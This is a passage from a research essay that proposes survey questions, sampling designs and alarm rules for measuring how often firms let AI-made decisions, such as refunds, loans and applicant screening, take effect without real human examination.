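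These differences could also make people in other sectors less careful. Ma and colleagues found that novices were the ones who delegated substantive choices and struggled to judge the result. Office staff who are given a ready-made agent may know less about how it fails than the developers who built it, and have no tests to catch its errors. Data on software developers might then show roughly when other sectors will delegate decisions, but understate the harm.

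Adoption figures can't show whether developers are a useful early warning for other sectors, because that depends on *f*, the share of AI-involving decisions that take effect unexamined. Testing it would require measuring *f* in the same way for code changes and for decisions in several later sectors, over a number of years and ideally within the same firms. Developers would be a useful early warning if *f* rose in software first and then in claims handling, lending and hiring after fairly similar delays. One sector following software could be a coincidence. Developers would not be a useful early warning if *f* rose in lending first, or if it rose in software but stayed flat elsewhere long after those sectors had adopted the same agents.

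It would also help to separate decisions by how easily someone can test and undo them. If people stop checking AI decisions because mistakes can be caught and reversed, unchecked delegation should spread from software to refunds and stock orders first, and to rejections of tenants and job applicants later. If it spreads to those rejections just as quickly, the volume of decisions is probably the stronger reason people stop checking, and a rise among software developers would be a warning for nearly everyone.

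## Survey questions that would measure delegation

Measuring *f*, the share of decisions involving AI that take effect unexamined, requires asking what happens between the AI's output and its effect. The regular official surveys don't include this question. But economists have long asked firms what a local manager can decide without head office, and much of their method carries over to AI.

### How economists measure delegation between people

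Interviewers for the World Management Survey telephone plant managers at medium-sized manufacturers. Using the survey's *2010 Manufacturing Survey Instrument* (2010), they ask for the largest capital investment the plant "could make without PRIOR authorization from CHQ" (central headquarters). If the manager answers zero, the interviewer asks whether the plant could buy a new computer, then asks follow-up questions.

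Three more questions cover hiring a permanent shop-floor worker, introducing new products, and sales and marketing. Interviewers score each answer from 1 to 5. For hiring, a plant with no authority, even to replace a worker, scores 1 and a plant with complete authority scores 5. A plant that needs headquarters' approval, and gets it 80% to 90% of the time, scores 3.

In *The Organization of Firms Across Countries* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012), when managers said that a decision was theirs but needed sign-off, interviewers asked how often headquarters gave it. The answer "So far it has never been refused" scored 4. The scale therefore measures practice more than official rules, and it treats approval that is always given as close to needing no approval.

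In 2006 they collected answers from almost 4,000 firms in 12 countries. They rescaled each of the four answers to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then averaged them. Plant managers had the most autonomy in countries such as Sweden, Britain and the United States, and little in Greece and Asia. But 81% of the variation between firms was unrelated to country or industry. If the delegation of decisions to AI varies as much within countries and industries, researchers can't reliably infer it from a firm's sector and will have to ask each firm.

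Bloom and his co-authors took several steps to get honest answers. Managers didn't know that the interviewer was scoring them, and interviewers knew nothing about the firm's finances. The questions were open ("what agreement would your plant need?"), which makes the best answer harder to guess than it is with yes-or-no questions.

They also tested the scores by interviewing 72 firms twice, with a different interviewer and a different manager at another plant. The two scores had a correlation of 0.51. If plants in the same firm really have the same autonomy, about half of the variation in scores from a single interview is noise. By a standard formula, averaging two interviews would raise the reliability from 0.51 to

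2 × 0.513 / (1 + 0.513) ≈ 0.68

Country averages also correlated with an older index of workplace hierarchy (0.80) and with how decentralised each country's government is (0.83). These correlations support the ranking of countries, but with at most 12 countries, they can't show whether any particular firm's score is right.

The US Census Bureau adapted the method for its Management and Organizational Practices Survey (MOPS), a written questionnaire for manufacturing plants. *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization and Growth in Bad Times* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2010 version, which 37,177 of 49,782 plants answered. It covered the same four decisions, plus product prices and pay rises of at least 10%. For investment, plants chose one of five ranges, from under $1,000 to $1 million or more. For the other decisions, they ticked "only at this establishment", "only at headquarters"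 or both.

These tick boxes are cheaper than interviews but leave out the follow-up question about sign-off. A plant could tick "both" whether headquarters never refuses its requests or often does.

Still, the survey answers predicted changes in firms' sales, as recorded in company accounts. In industries whose exports fell in the 2008–09 recession, sales fell by 8.2% a year at firms that had given plant managers more power, compared with 11.8% at more centralised ones. Aghion and colleagues found a similar gap among the American plants. One lesson Jarmin (2026) draws from MOPS in *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics* is that businesses can answer qualitative questions.

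A panel should ask managers only how they handle decisions now and repeat the question over time, because their recollections of five years ago would probably understate the change. In the 2010 MOPS, plants described their practices both that year and in 2005. From those answers, Aghion and colleagues estimated that 96.5% of a plant's difference from the average persists from one year to the next, which implies that 84% would remain after five years. Repeated World Management Survey interviews gave 70.7%, which implies that 18% would remain. Aghion and colleagues think the first estimate is too high because of faulty recall and the second too low because of noise in the scores.

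### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. In its model, a subordinate proposes a project to a boss, who has the right to overrule it. If the boss has learned enough to judge the proposal, which happens with probability E, she picks the project she prefers. Otherwise she "rubber-stamps" the proposal, because choosing another project blindly could be worse. The subordinate then has real authority, although the boss still has formal authority.

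Nominal review is the same situation with AI as the subordinate. The reviewer keeps the right to refuse, but the AI's output determines the decision. If the AI is usually right and reading a file takes ten minutes, approving files without reading them can be a sensible use of the reviewer's time. Aghion and Tirole identify overload and urgency as two conditions that shift real authority to the subordinate, and both become more likely when AI produces more output than its reviewers can read.

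The subordinate in the model pursues private benefits, but the argument also applies to an AI with no interests of its own, as long as its recommendations sometimes differ from what an informed reviewer would choose.

The model also shows why a firm's rate of corrections is hard to interpret. Let E be the share of reviewed cases that the reviewer really examines, and α the share in which the AI's recommendation matches what an informed reviewer would choose. A reviewer changes the result only after examining a case and disagreeing, so the share of recommendations that reviewers change is

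R = E × (1 − α)

This assumes that the AI is equally reliable in the cases that reviewers examine and the ones they don't. Consider two invented lenders. At the first, reviewers examine 90% of cases and the AI is wrong in 2% of them. At the second, they examine 9% and the AI is wrong in 20%. Both lenders report that reviewers change 1.8% of recommendations:

0.90 × 0.02 = 0.09 × 0.20 = 0.018

The first has careful staff and good software, and the second has delegated nine-tenths of its reviewed decisions to bad software.

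### Six draft questions

The six items below are our own proposal, and nobody has tested them. They use refunds as the example, but survey designers could instead use credit limits, job applicant shortlists or stock orders.

| Item | Draft wording | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Named decision | "In the last four weeks, about how many refund requests did this business decide?" | *a*, by weighting each firm by its decisions |
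| 2. Who or what settles it | "About what percentage went through each of these routes?" | *u*, and a first estimate of *f* |
| 3. Spending limit | "What is the largest refund that software can pay before a person approves it?" | An upper limit on the part of *f* with no prior approval |
| 4. Changes at review | "Of the last 100 software recommendations that a person reviewed, how many did the person change or reject?" | The part of *f* that comes from nominal review, if combined with other evidence |
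| 5. Time | "On the last full working day, how many refund requests did staff review, and how many hours did this take in total?" | The same part of *f* |
| 6. Fallback | "If the software stopped working today, could staff be deciding the usual number of requests without it within a week?" | No term of D; how hard the delegation would be to reverse |

Item 2 would offer five routes and "don't know":

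- A person decided without a summary, score or recommendation from software.
- A person opened the case, considered what the software had produced, and decided.
- A person approved the software's result without opening the case.
- The software's result took effect and a person checked it later.
- The software's result took effect and nobody checked it.

If the software is AI, *u* is the sum of the last four routes, and *f* is the last three routes' share of that sum. The third route is nominal review. A respondent who can't estimate percentages could mark only the usual route, but that answer would be much less useful for early warning, because a shop could go from settling 5% of refunds without examination to settling 45% that way and still truthfully report that a person usually examines them.

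The spending limit is the item most similar to the World Management Survey's investment question. If software can pay refunds of up to £50 and 70% of requests are for £50 or less, at most 70% of refunds can go out without a person approving them first. Managers might raise the limit some time before the software makes much use of the higher limit, which would make item 3 a leading indicator. But a limit per case doesn't restrict the total, so the software could commit £100,000 by paying 5,000 refunds of £20. For decisions that don't involve money, the item could list actions in order of severity. In recruitment, these might be ranking an applicant, hiding the application from the recruiter and sending a rejection.

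Item 6 is included because Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on whether people could take decisions back from AI. A shop that delegates every refund but keeps trained staff could take those decisions back quickly. But a shop with a delegation share of zero, where staff examine every case, might still be unable to cope without the AI's summaries.

Two instruments from 2026 influenced this design, partly by showing what to avoid. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 students carry out five tasks with an AI agent and rate, from 1 to 5, how much they wanted it to ask before acting. Sending an email to a professor scored highest, at 4.65. Checking that coursework was ready to submit scored lower, despite having higher stakes. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people care most about approving actions that others will see and that nobody can undo. A single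 question about whether a firm "lets AI act" would average over such differences, so the draft asks about one decision at a time.

For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults about 45 possible uses of AI agents, from travel booking to emotional support. To limit the burden on respondents, they showed each person nine uses, one picked at random from the five in each area of life, which still gave about 58 ratings per use. They conclude that delegation has several parts, including who carries out the task and who has final authority. Many respondents wanted AI to do much of the work while a person kept the final say.

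Both instruments, like the survey of Microsoft developers, measure what people want rather than what they do. The draft therefore leaves out questions about preferences, trust or willingness.

### From answers to a delegation share

An invented panel of retailers shows how the items fit together. In four weeks the retailers decide 100,000 refund requests. Those that use AI decide 60,000, so *a* is 0.6. AI plays a part in 30,000 of these, so *u* is 0.5. Software pays 6,000 of the 30,000 without prior approval, and managers report that staff examine the other 24,000. Taken at face value, *f* is 6,000 out of 30,000, or 0.2, and the delegation share is

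0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.06, or 6%

Now suppose that a check finds staff really examine only 75% of the cases they approve. If n is the share of AI-involving decisions that take effect without prior approval, then

f = n + (1 − n) × (1 − E)

With n = 0.2 and E = 0.75, *f* is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. The delegation share is 12%, twice the share implied by the managers' answers. Half of the delegation is nominal review, which managers may not know about or may not want to report.

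### Checking what firms report

Respondents' ignorance is the easiest problem to reduce. The head of the refunds team knows more about refunds than whoever receives the survey, and a reviewer on that team knows whether people open the files. Panel staff should ask each of them item 2 separately. The 0.51 correlation between World Management Survey interviews suggests that one person's answers can be very noisy, even when a trained interviewer asks the questions. Where the two answers differ widely, panel staff could ask the firm for a sample of its records. As with code changes, these can show that a review was nominal, for instance if nobody opened the file, but not that it was careful.

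Flattering answers are harder to prevent, because few managers will admit that their staff approve things without reading them. Asking for numbers helps. Managers would probably say yes to "Do staff check the software's work carefully?" In item 5, they instead give a count and a number of hours, from which researchers can calculate the time per case. Managers could still invent both numbers, but researchers could check them against approval times in the firm's software.

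A lender with a legal duty to keep a person in charge won't readily tell its regulator that the person's review is nominal. A delegation panel would therefore need a promise like the one in BTOS, where the Census Bureau tells businesses that the law allows it to use their answers only to produce statistics. That makes a statistical office a better host than a regulator.

A firm can use AI without anyone there knowing, because the AI is built into a vendor's software. A recruitment agency might buy an applicant-tracking system that ranks candidates with a language model, and believe that it uses no AI. Items 2 to 5 therefore mention only "software", so the agency can report that nobody opened 80% of the applications even if it doesn't know what ranked them. Panel staff would then ask for the product's name and find out from the vendor whether the product uses AI for that decision. If the software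 follows fixed rules, the decision is automated but doesn't count towards *u* or *f*. It would still be worth recording, because the vendor may add AI later without the agency noticing.

High agreement between reviewers and AI is the hardest answer to interpret, as the two lenders with identical correction rates showed. Seeded errors could tell them apart. With the firm's consent, panel staff would slip a few wrong recommendations into the review queue and count how many the reviewers catch. In these cases the AI's recommendation is wrong by design, so 1 − α equals 1 and the catch rate is

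C = E × s

where s is the chance that a reviewer who examines a case notices the error. If s is close to 1, the first lender's reviewers would catch about 90 errors in 100 and the second's about nine.

The test works only if the seeded errors are well chosen. A good one contradicts a plain fact that appears only in the file. For example, the software might recommend a refund when the receipt shows a different customer's name. If it recommends a refund of £9,000 for a £9 mug, a reviewer can spot the mistake without opening the file. If the mistake takes an expert an hour to find, careful reviewers will miss it and look negligent. To estimate s, panel staff could give some reviewers a separate batch and ask them to examine every case.

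The firm has to stop seeded cases before they reach a customer. It should also tell staff that such tests happen, which may make them more attentive and raise the catch rate above that of an ordinary week. The test would therefore tend to understate nominal review. It also costs too much to run at every firm in every round, so the survey would have to use a small subsample.

Time per review is easier to collect, but it can understate or overstate how carefully people check. Twenty seconds may be enough for a receipt, and a reviewer may leave a file open during lunch. The best comparison is the time staff take to make the same decision at firms where they work without AI. If they need four minutes per request and reviewers of AI recommendations take 15 seconds, good summaries may explain some of the difference, but the gap would justify a seeded-error test.

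### Testing, skip rules and burden

Respondents easily misread questions about decisions, as the Census Bureau found with MOPS. Buffington, Herrell and Ohlmacher (2016), in *The Management and Organizational Practices Survey (MOPS)*, describe 27 test interviews for the 2010 version and 32 for the 2015 one. One question asked whether the plant was at the same location as the company's headquarters "in 2010 and 2015". Some respondents thought it was about whether the company had moved. Respondents who misunderstood it could skip the whole section on decision authority by mistake, because plants at the same site as their headquarters did not have to answer that section.

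The testers also noticed when one answer was too obviously the best. A question on how many performance indicators a plant monitored first offered "1-2", "3 or more" and "None". The Bureau split "3 or more" into "3-9" and "10 or more", so that a sensible manager could choose an answer below the highest. Item 2 has a similar weakness, since opening every case sounds the most responsible. An introductory line could say that different routes suit different businesses, and interviewers could test whether this changes the answers.

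Most respondents in the 2015 tests worked in finance, so they often took "data" in a question to mean only financial data. *Findings and Recommendations from the Second Round of Cognitive Testing* (Pick and Brennan 2015) recommended stating which kind of data was meant. The Bureau had added the questions in 2010, too late to test them, and it kept the vague wording so that new results would be comparable with those from 2010. A delegation panel should therefore test its wording before the first round, because improving it later would make the results no longer comparable with earlier rounds.

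The phrase "opened the case" most needs testing, because some reviewers may count reading the AI's summary as opening it. An interviewer could ask a reviewer to pull up the last three requests and describe what happened to each, then compare the account with the routes the reviewer ticked. The tests should include both managers and reviewers in each type of business. When the Bureau adapted MOPS for hospitals, it interviewed 18 chief nursing officers and 13 chief financial officers, according to *Developing Content for the Management and Organizational Practices Survey-Hospitals (MOPS-HP)*.

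Skip rules save time but can remove the firms a panel needs. For example, the BTOS supplement let firms that reported no AI use skip the question on replaced tasks, so a firm unaware of the AI in its recruitment software could have skipped it. The questionnaire also offered "do not know" for whether AI had replaced existing software, but not for whether it had taken over employees' tasks or affected employment. Respondents who didn't know had to guess or leave the question blank.

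The draft module would skip only firms that don't make the named decision. Firms whose staff decide without software would still answer item 5, which provides the comparison for review times. This would also give respondents less reason to say "no software" to finish early. The MOPS testers recommended putting answers that trigger a skip at the end of the list, so that people read the others first.

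The supplement's extra questions took about a minute each, so the six items would take about six minutes, but only if the respondent knew the answers. Respondents in Pick and Brennan's interviews expected MOPS to take from 30 minutes to an entire day. The longest estimates were for firms that would have to consult several departments. Items 4 and 5 could similarly lengthen the survey if the numbers are in another team's records.

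The simplest remedy is to ask each firm about one decision. Wheeler and colleagues' random assignment is a good model, but a panel should ask each firm about the same decision in every round so that changes are visible. Spending limits and fallback plans probably change slowly enough that the survey could ask about them only every few months. That would leave four questions for an ordinary round, which the head of one team could answer with a colleague's help.

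## Sampling, alert rules and the upkeep of a panel

The draft questions could go to two linked samples. In a broad survey, firms across the economy would answer one question to show how common delegation is. Firms in larger samples from a few sectors would answer the full module every quarter to help detect changes early.

### A broad survey and a few larger samples

The broad survey needs to ask about a decision that firms in every industry make. Choosing which job applicants to interview would suit, because nearly every employer hires at some point and wrongly rejected applicants rarely find out why. BTOS could include the question. It collects about 117,000 replies in 12 weeks, and if a fifth of those firms had recently chosen people to interview, about 23,000 could say how they did it. Firms in the sector samples would answer the same question, along with others about a decision typical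 of their sector, so that researchers could compare each sector with the whole economy.

Firms would stay in the sector samples for four years, with new firms replacing a quarter of them each year. BTOS drops every firm after one year, so these samples would need separate recruitment. At the BTOS response rate of about 10%, getting 800 replies would take 8,000 invitations, and the firms that refused might well be the ones with the most to hide. It would be better to start in a country where the law requires firms to answer, as Ireland's does for its technology survey.

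Staying on the panel for a long time can itself change a firm's answers. In 2000, the Dutch labour force survey began interviewing each household five times. *Measuring discontinuities due to survey process redesigns* (van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam, 2017) reports that it then became very visible that results depended on how often a household had already taken part. Similarly, a manager who has to report every quarter how many files the staff opened may start telling them to open more. Because new firms would join each year, the panel's staff could estimate this effect by comparing newcomers with firms that have answered before.

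### Choosing the sectors

A good sentinel sector makes many similar decisions on computers, those decisions can be counted, and mistakes do serious harm. The sector already uses AI, but people still examine most cases, so *f* has room to rise. Software development meets most of these conditions, but it is a special case because code can be tested and mistakes are easy to correct. Three other candidates are below.

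| | Small-business loans | Recruitment agencies | Unemployment benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Approve or refuse a loan | Choose which applicants an employer sees | Accept or refuse a claim |
| Harm from a mistake | A sound business may fail | A good applicant loses a job | A household loses income |
| What to count | Loan applications decided | Job applications received | Claims decided |
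| Main difficulty | A few large banks may dominate | Agencies may not know that their software uses AI | BTOS excludes public agencies |

Small-business loans are a better choice than credit cards because lenders automated many card decisions long before chatbots existed, and *f* can't serve as a warning if it is already close to 100%. Recruitment agencies are harder to survey, but the sample should include small ones because even a tiny agency can screen thousands of people.

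Benefit agencies need a different design. Each American state runs its own unemployment insurance, so a panel could include every state's agency and have no sampling error between agencies. Panel staff could draw 200 recent decisions at random from each agency and check whether anyone had opened the file. An audit office might be a better host than a statistical office, since auditors are used to examining public records. There may still be time to collect a baseline. The commentary *What AI’s workplace adoption means for government agencies* (Breeden, 2026) describes government leaders as still testing ways to bring everyday uses of AI into the public sector.

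A sector is often too broad a unit to sample. Kent Applied found that nursing and residential care facilities used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services, although official statistics put them in one sector. The panel should therefore recruit organisations that make a particular decision, whatever their industry code.

### How small a change the panel could detect

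The smallest change that a comparison of two independent waves can reliably detect is about

2.8 × √(deff × 2p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share being measured, n is the number of replies in each wave, and deff is the design effect, the ratio of the variance to that of a simple random sample of the same size. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false positives to 5%, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size.

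Suppose that 4% of firms in a sector say they usually let AI decide without examination. With 800 replies and a design effect of 1.5, the smallest detectable change is

2.8 × √(1.5 × 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 / 800) ≈ 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points

The share would have to nearly double, to 7.4%, before the panel would be fairly certain to detect the change. Detecting a change of one percentage point would take about 9,000 replies per wave.

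Staff can gain precision in two ways without surveying more firms. They can pool several waves, which enlarges the sample but delays the result. They can also follow the same firms, because a firm that always delegates more than the others raises both readings equally and so doesn't affect the difference. If firms' answers in the two waves have a correlation ρ, following the same firms multiplies the variance of the change by 1 − ρ. The table assumes that ρ is 0.7, which is about the year-to-year persistence of plant managers' autonomy in repeated interviews.

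| Comparison | Smallest detectable change from 4% |
|---|---|
| Two waves, different firms | 3.4 points |
| Two waves, with a quarter of the firms replaced in between | 2.3 points |
| Two waves, same firms | 1.8 points |
| Four pooled waves against the previous four, different firms each time | 1.7 points |

Surveying the same firms in each wave improves precision about as much as pooling four waves, without a year's wait for the result. The improvement is smaller if respondents answer carelessly, because careless answers lower the correlation between a firm's responses from one wave to the next.

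These figures give each firm equal weight, but the delegation share is a share of decisions. If ten of the 800 lenders made half of the loan decisions, weighting by decisions would raise the design effect to about 20 and the smallest detectable change between independent waves to 12 points. The remedy is to include the ten largest lenders in every wave instead of sampling them at random, and to work hard to keep them in the panel.

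A low starting level can also prevent publication. The Census Bureau withholds any BTOS estimate whose standard error is more than half the estimate. With 800 replies and a design effect of 1.5, that rule would suppress any share below about 0.7%. A panel that followed it would publish nothing during the quiet period it needs for a baseline, so it should at least publish pooled figures or an upper limit.

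### An alarm that adds up small rises

A slow rise may never produce a large difference between two waves. The cumulative sum, a rule that factories use to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment, adds up small excesses instead:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ₀ − k)

Each quarter, the analyst subtracts the baseline μ₀ and an allowance k for ordinary variation from the new reading x_t, then adds the result to the previous total, S_{t−1}. The analyst resets a negative total to zero. The alarm goes off when the total exceeds a limit h.

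In this invented series, the baseline is 4%, k is 0.25 points and h is 1.5 points. The true share rises to 4.8% in the fifth quarter.

| Quarter | Reading | Reading − μ₀ − k | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2% | −0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.9% | −0.35 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.5% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4.1% | −0.15 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 4.8% | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 4.6% | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 5.1% | 0.85 | 1.85 (alarm) |

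No two readings differ by more than 1.2 points. Even with the same 800 firms throughout, a difference between two waves would have to be about 1.3 points to be statistically significant, so comparing waves in pairs would not have detected a change.

A lower limit triggers alarms earlier but also produces more false alarms. The next table uses a standard approximation for quarterly readings with a random error of about half a point, roughly the error that remains when a survey follows the same firms over time.

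| Limit h | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after a half-point rise | Average delay after a one-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 years | 13 months | 6 months |
| 1.5 | 30 years | 19 months | 8 months |
| 2.0 | 85 years | 25 months | 10 months |

If each combination of sector and decision produced one false alarm in 30 years, a panel that tracked 20 combinations would get one about every 18 months. I would still choose 1.5 or lower, since a false alarm leads only to an inquiry and a missed rise may be hard to reverse.

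The baseline matters as much as the limit. A baseline averaged over eight quarters would have a standard error of almost 0.2 points. If it were 0.2 points too low, false alarms would come every six years instead of every 30.

A change of wording can also set off the alarm. If a new question added one point to the reported share while firms' behaviour stayed the same, the total would climb by about 0.75 each quarter and pass the limit in the third. The 2025 change to BTOS, which added about seven points, would have set it off at once. A rewording that lowers the reported share is more dangerous, because it can hide a real rise.

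Replacing the sample can have similar effects. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg fitted two straight lines to the first BTOS series and found that growth in adoption rose from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 25, 2024. The Census Bureau had replaced the survey's entire sample on August 12. Adoption may have accelerated then, but because the fitted lines have to meet, a one-off jump between samples could also appear as a change in slope. Poleg describes the breakpoint as exploratory, whereas a panel should set its alert rule before the data arrive.

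### Changing a question without losing the series

The panel will eventually have to reword a question. The safest method is to give the old wording to a random half of the firms and the new wording to the other half in the same quarter. If 4.0% say yes to the old question and 5.2% to the new one, the change in wording accounts for about 1.2 points, apart from chance. Staff should publish both figures, the difference and its margin of error, so that anyone can join the two series.

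Dutch statisticians learned the value of parallel runs from a crime survey. In 2005 they changed the questionnaire and moved many interviews to the telephone, but had no money to run the old survey alongside the new one. The estimated number of offences jumped just as the government was pursuing a strong policy to reduce crime. Van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam report that Statistics Netherlands included at least a small parallel run in its later redesigns of the survey.

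Running the old and new surveys in parallel also makes it possible to return to the old one. *Quality procedures for survey transitions* (van den Brakel, Smith and Compton, 2008) describes a test in which about 52,500 people answered an old police survey and 5,500 answered a new one. Satisfaction with the police differed by about 10% between the two, which was part of the reason the interior ministry kept the old survey going for another year.

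A split test of 800 firms could detect a wording effect only if it were about 4.8 points or larger. The broad survey, with its 23,000 answers on job applicants, could detect an effect of 0.9 points in a single quarter. The panel's researchers could then use that survey's estimate to correct the results for each sector, assuming the wording affects all sectors alike. Statistics Netherlands made the same kind of assumption about 25 police regions in 2008, when it surveyed 6,500 people under a new design alongside the regular 19,000.

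One overlapping quarter may not be enough, because the effect of the new wording may change as delegation grows. Suppose the new question later gives 12%. If its wording always adds 1.2 points, the old question would have given 10.8%. If it always raises the answer by 30%, the old question would have given 9.2%. *Estimation of discontinuities from the introduction of tablet based data collection* (Smith et al., 2024) describes a recommended sequence in which a survey starts with a small group on the new method, extends it, and finally leaves a small group on the old one. In the panel, answers from that last group would show which correction was right.

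When a parallel run is impossible, *Intervention analysis with state-space models to estimate discontinuities* (2010) offers a statistical substitute. It models the trend in the old series and estimates how far the new readings depart from it. This method is poorly suited to an early-warning system because the estimate becomes accurate only as new readings accumulate, and a sharp rise in delegation that coincided with the change in wording would look like an effect of the wording.

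At least one question should never change. The draft items ask what "software" does, which has the unplanned advantage that an order to rename AI would not require rewording them.

### Protecting the wording

Good statistical practice won't help if someone outside the statistical office can change the questions. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025) promises 30 days of public comment before any substantive revision to BTOS. The "Super Intelligence" wording went into use 20 days after the president's order, which left too little time for a full comment period. In the same notice, the Bureau said it would submit the final questions for its AI supplement as a "non-substantive change", so the protection depends on what counts as "substantive".

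Politicians can also affect what an agency publishes. On June 4, 2026, the US Department of Commerce restricted how the Census Bureau may protect respondents' privacy. The bureau's main remaining options are to suppress figures or make them coarser. The Association of Public Data Users expects small areas and detailed groups to be affected most (*Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)*, 2026). The figures for 800 lenders or 50 benefit agencies could be affected just as much.

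*The Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency (AI DATA) Act of 2026* (Kelly, 2026) summarises a US Senate bill that would require BTOS to include questions on AI adoption and its effects on the workforce every quarter for ten years. That would make the questions harder to drop, but the summary mentions no safeguard for their wording. A stronger law would forbid any change to the core question unless the old and new versions were run in parallel, and would require the agency to publish who asked for the change and why. A second host, such as a central bank or another country's statistical office, would keep asking the question during a government shutdown.

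### Linking answers to AI providers' records

Linked records could reveal what respondents leave out. If a lender reports that AI made 1,000 loan recommendations last month and the provider's log contains 5,000, somebody should ask about the other 4,000. They might be tests, repeated requests, or decisions the respondent didn't know about.

*Census Bureau AI Integration* (2026), a blog post, describes a proposal by Christos Makridis and Erik Brynjolfsson for a "Generative AI Intensity Index" that would combine surveys with providers' usage data. The index would track adoption by sector and region, so the two sources wouldn't have to be linked firm by firm. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) points out that AI companies define their data differently and that researchers often can't get the data. It suggests that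 a research hub at the US Department of Labor could support common standards.

Anthropic has already linked survey answers to its users' sessions, but a panel of firms raises harder privacy questions. A provider shouldn't learn which customers are in the panel or what they said about its product. The simplest solution is for each firm to download a summary of its own records and send it to the statistical office. The summary would need only the number of AI outputs for the chosen decision, the number that a person approved and the times of approval. It should leave out the text of the records, because a firm can't consent on behalf of the job applicants whose CVs are in it.

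Researchers could do the analysis securely in federal research centres, which require special permission and a promise of confidentiality. *Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)* (Boettcher, 2024) lists individual BTOS responses among the data available there.

Voluntary consent would bias the results. Suppose 300 of 800 firms agree to the link and 5% of them delegate the decision, compared with 12% of the 500 that refuse. The linked records would show 5%, while the true share among all 800 is 9.4%. Linked firms are therefore better for checking the survey's answers than for estimating how common delegation is. Even for that check, the firm would have to add the approval records from its own software.

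### Are the thresholds arbitrary?

Nobody knows what level of delegation would be harmful, so a critic could say that an alarm at 5% means no more than one at 15%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lends some support to this objection by arguing that people are permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence over important decisions and have no realistic way to restore it. Dependence on AI or temporary delegation isn't enough, so on that view no value of D is dangerous in itself.

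*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also warns against treating indicators of AI progress as "trip wires" that automatically trigger a response. According to the paper, the indicators are useful because they structure ongoing assessment and give people a shared vocabulary.

I think both points are right about policy, but they aren't reasons to drop the alarm. Crossing CDC's influenza baseline is only a signal for doctors to look more closely, and that baseline isn't the level at which influenza becomes harmful either. When an alarm on delegation goes off, the panel should likewise have to start an inquiry, such as seeded-error tests at the firms where the share rose, and leave any decision about new rules until later. The inquiry needs to be automatic, because otherwise a government that dislikes the result can dismiss the threshold as arbitrary.

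Data from outages could also make the threshold less arbitrary. When an AI provider's service fails for a day, the panel could record how many decisions each firm still makes and compare this with the firm's answer to the draft question on whether staff could cope without the software. If firms cope well until they delegate about 40% of decisions and badly above that, 40% is a meaningful limit. If the ability to cope declines steadily as D rises, or is unrelated to D, the panel should base its alarm on the fallback question instead.

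### Do the sentinel firms lead?

Sentinel firms might be unusual without being early. For example, loan officers could stop reading files for reasons that apply only to lending, and the rest of the economy might never follow. A sector's lead can also shrink. In Kent Applied's 12-week averages, the rate of AI use in health care was 2.9 points above the national rate in the winter of 2025–26, but only 1.8 points above it by the following autumn.

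The sector samples and the broad survey should share a question so that researchers can compare when a change appears in each. If lenders start letting AI reject job applicants without human review, and firms in other sectors do the same a year later, the change among lenders was an early warning. Researchers should record the order they expect before the first wave, because it is easy to pick a sector where the practice has already risen and conclude afterwards that it led the others. One such sequence would prove little unless several decisions, in several countries, followed the same order with similar delays.

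If a panel failed this test, its operators could no longer claim that it predicts the rest of the economy, and they should replace the sectors that didn't lead. The panel would still have measured delegation in lending, recruitment and benefits, where a rise matters even if other sectors don't follow.

Asking managers about their plans might add some lead time. Firms have lately predicted their own AI use fairly well in BTOS. Managers might be equally good at predicting whether they will raise the largest refund that software can issue without human approval, but nobody has tested this.

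### What others had proposed by late 2026

As of early December 2026, no official body or research group appears to have proposed a panel on delegation. Kelly's bill comes closest among official proposals because it would guarantee a long quarterly series, but it covers adoption and jobs rather than delegation.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics plans to add AI questions to its American Time Use Survey, in which people record what they did over 24 hours. The Federal Register's *Proposed Information Collection ATUS Artificial Intelligence (AI) Questions* (2026) invited comments until September 8. According to FedScoop, the Bureau wants to know when, how and for which tasks people use AI. These data would be valuable, but a time diary would miss decisions that people spent no time on.

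The Tony Blair Institute's *Building a Future-Ready Evidence Base in the UK* calls for official statistics that track structural change as it happens instead of in periodic snapshots. It makes a general case for earlier detection but does not propose a design for a panel.

The Foundation for American Innovation has the most developed proposal for survey questions. It suggests adding three monthly questions to the Current Population Survey, which covers about 60,000 households, and a longer annual supplement. It also wants AI questions in a new study that will follow young Americans for decades, starting in 2027. The annual supplement would include questions on whether people use AI systems that can attempt "multi-step computer projects independently" and how many tasks AI has replaced. It has no question on whether anyone examines the result, but one would fit well after the question about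 independent projects.
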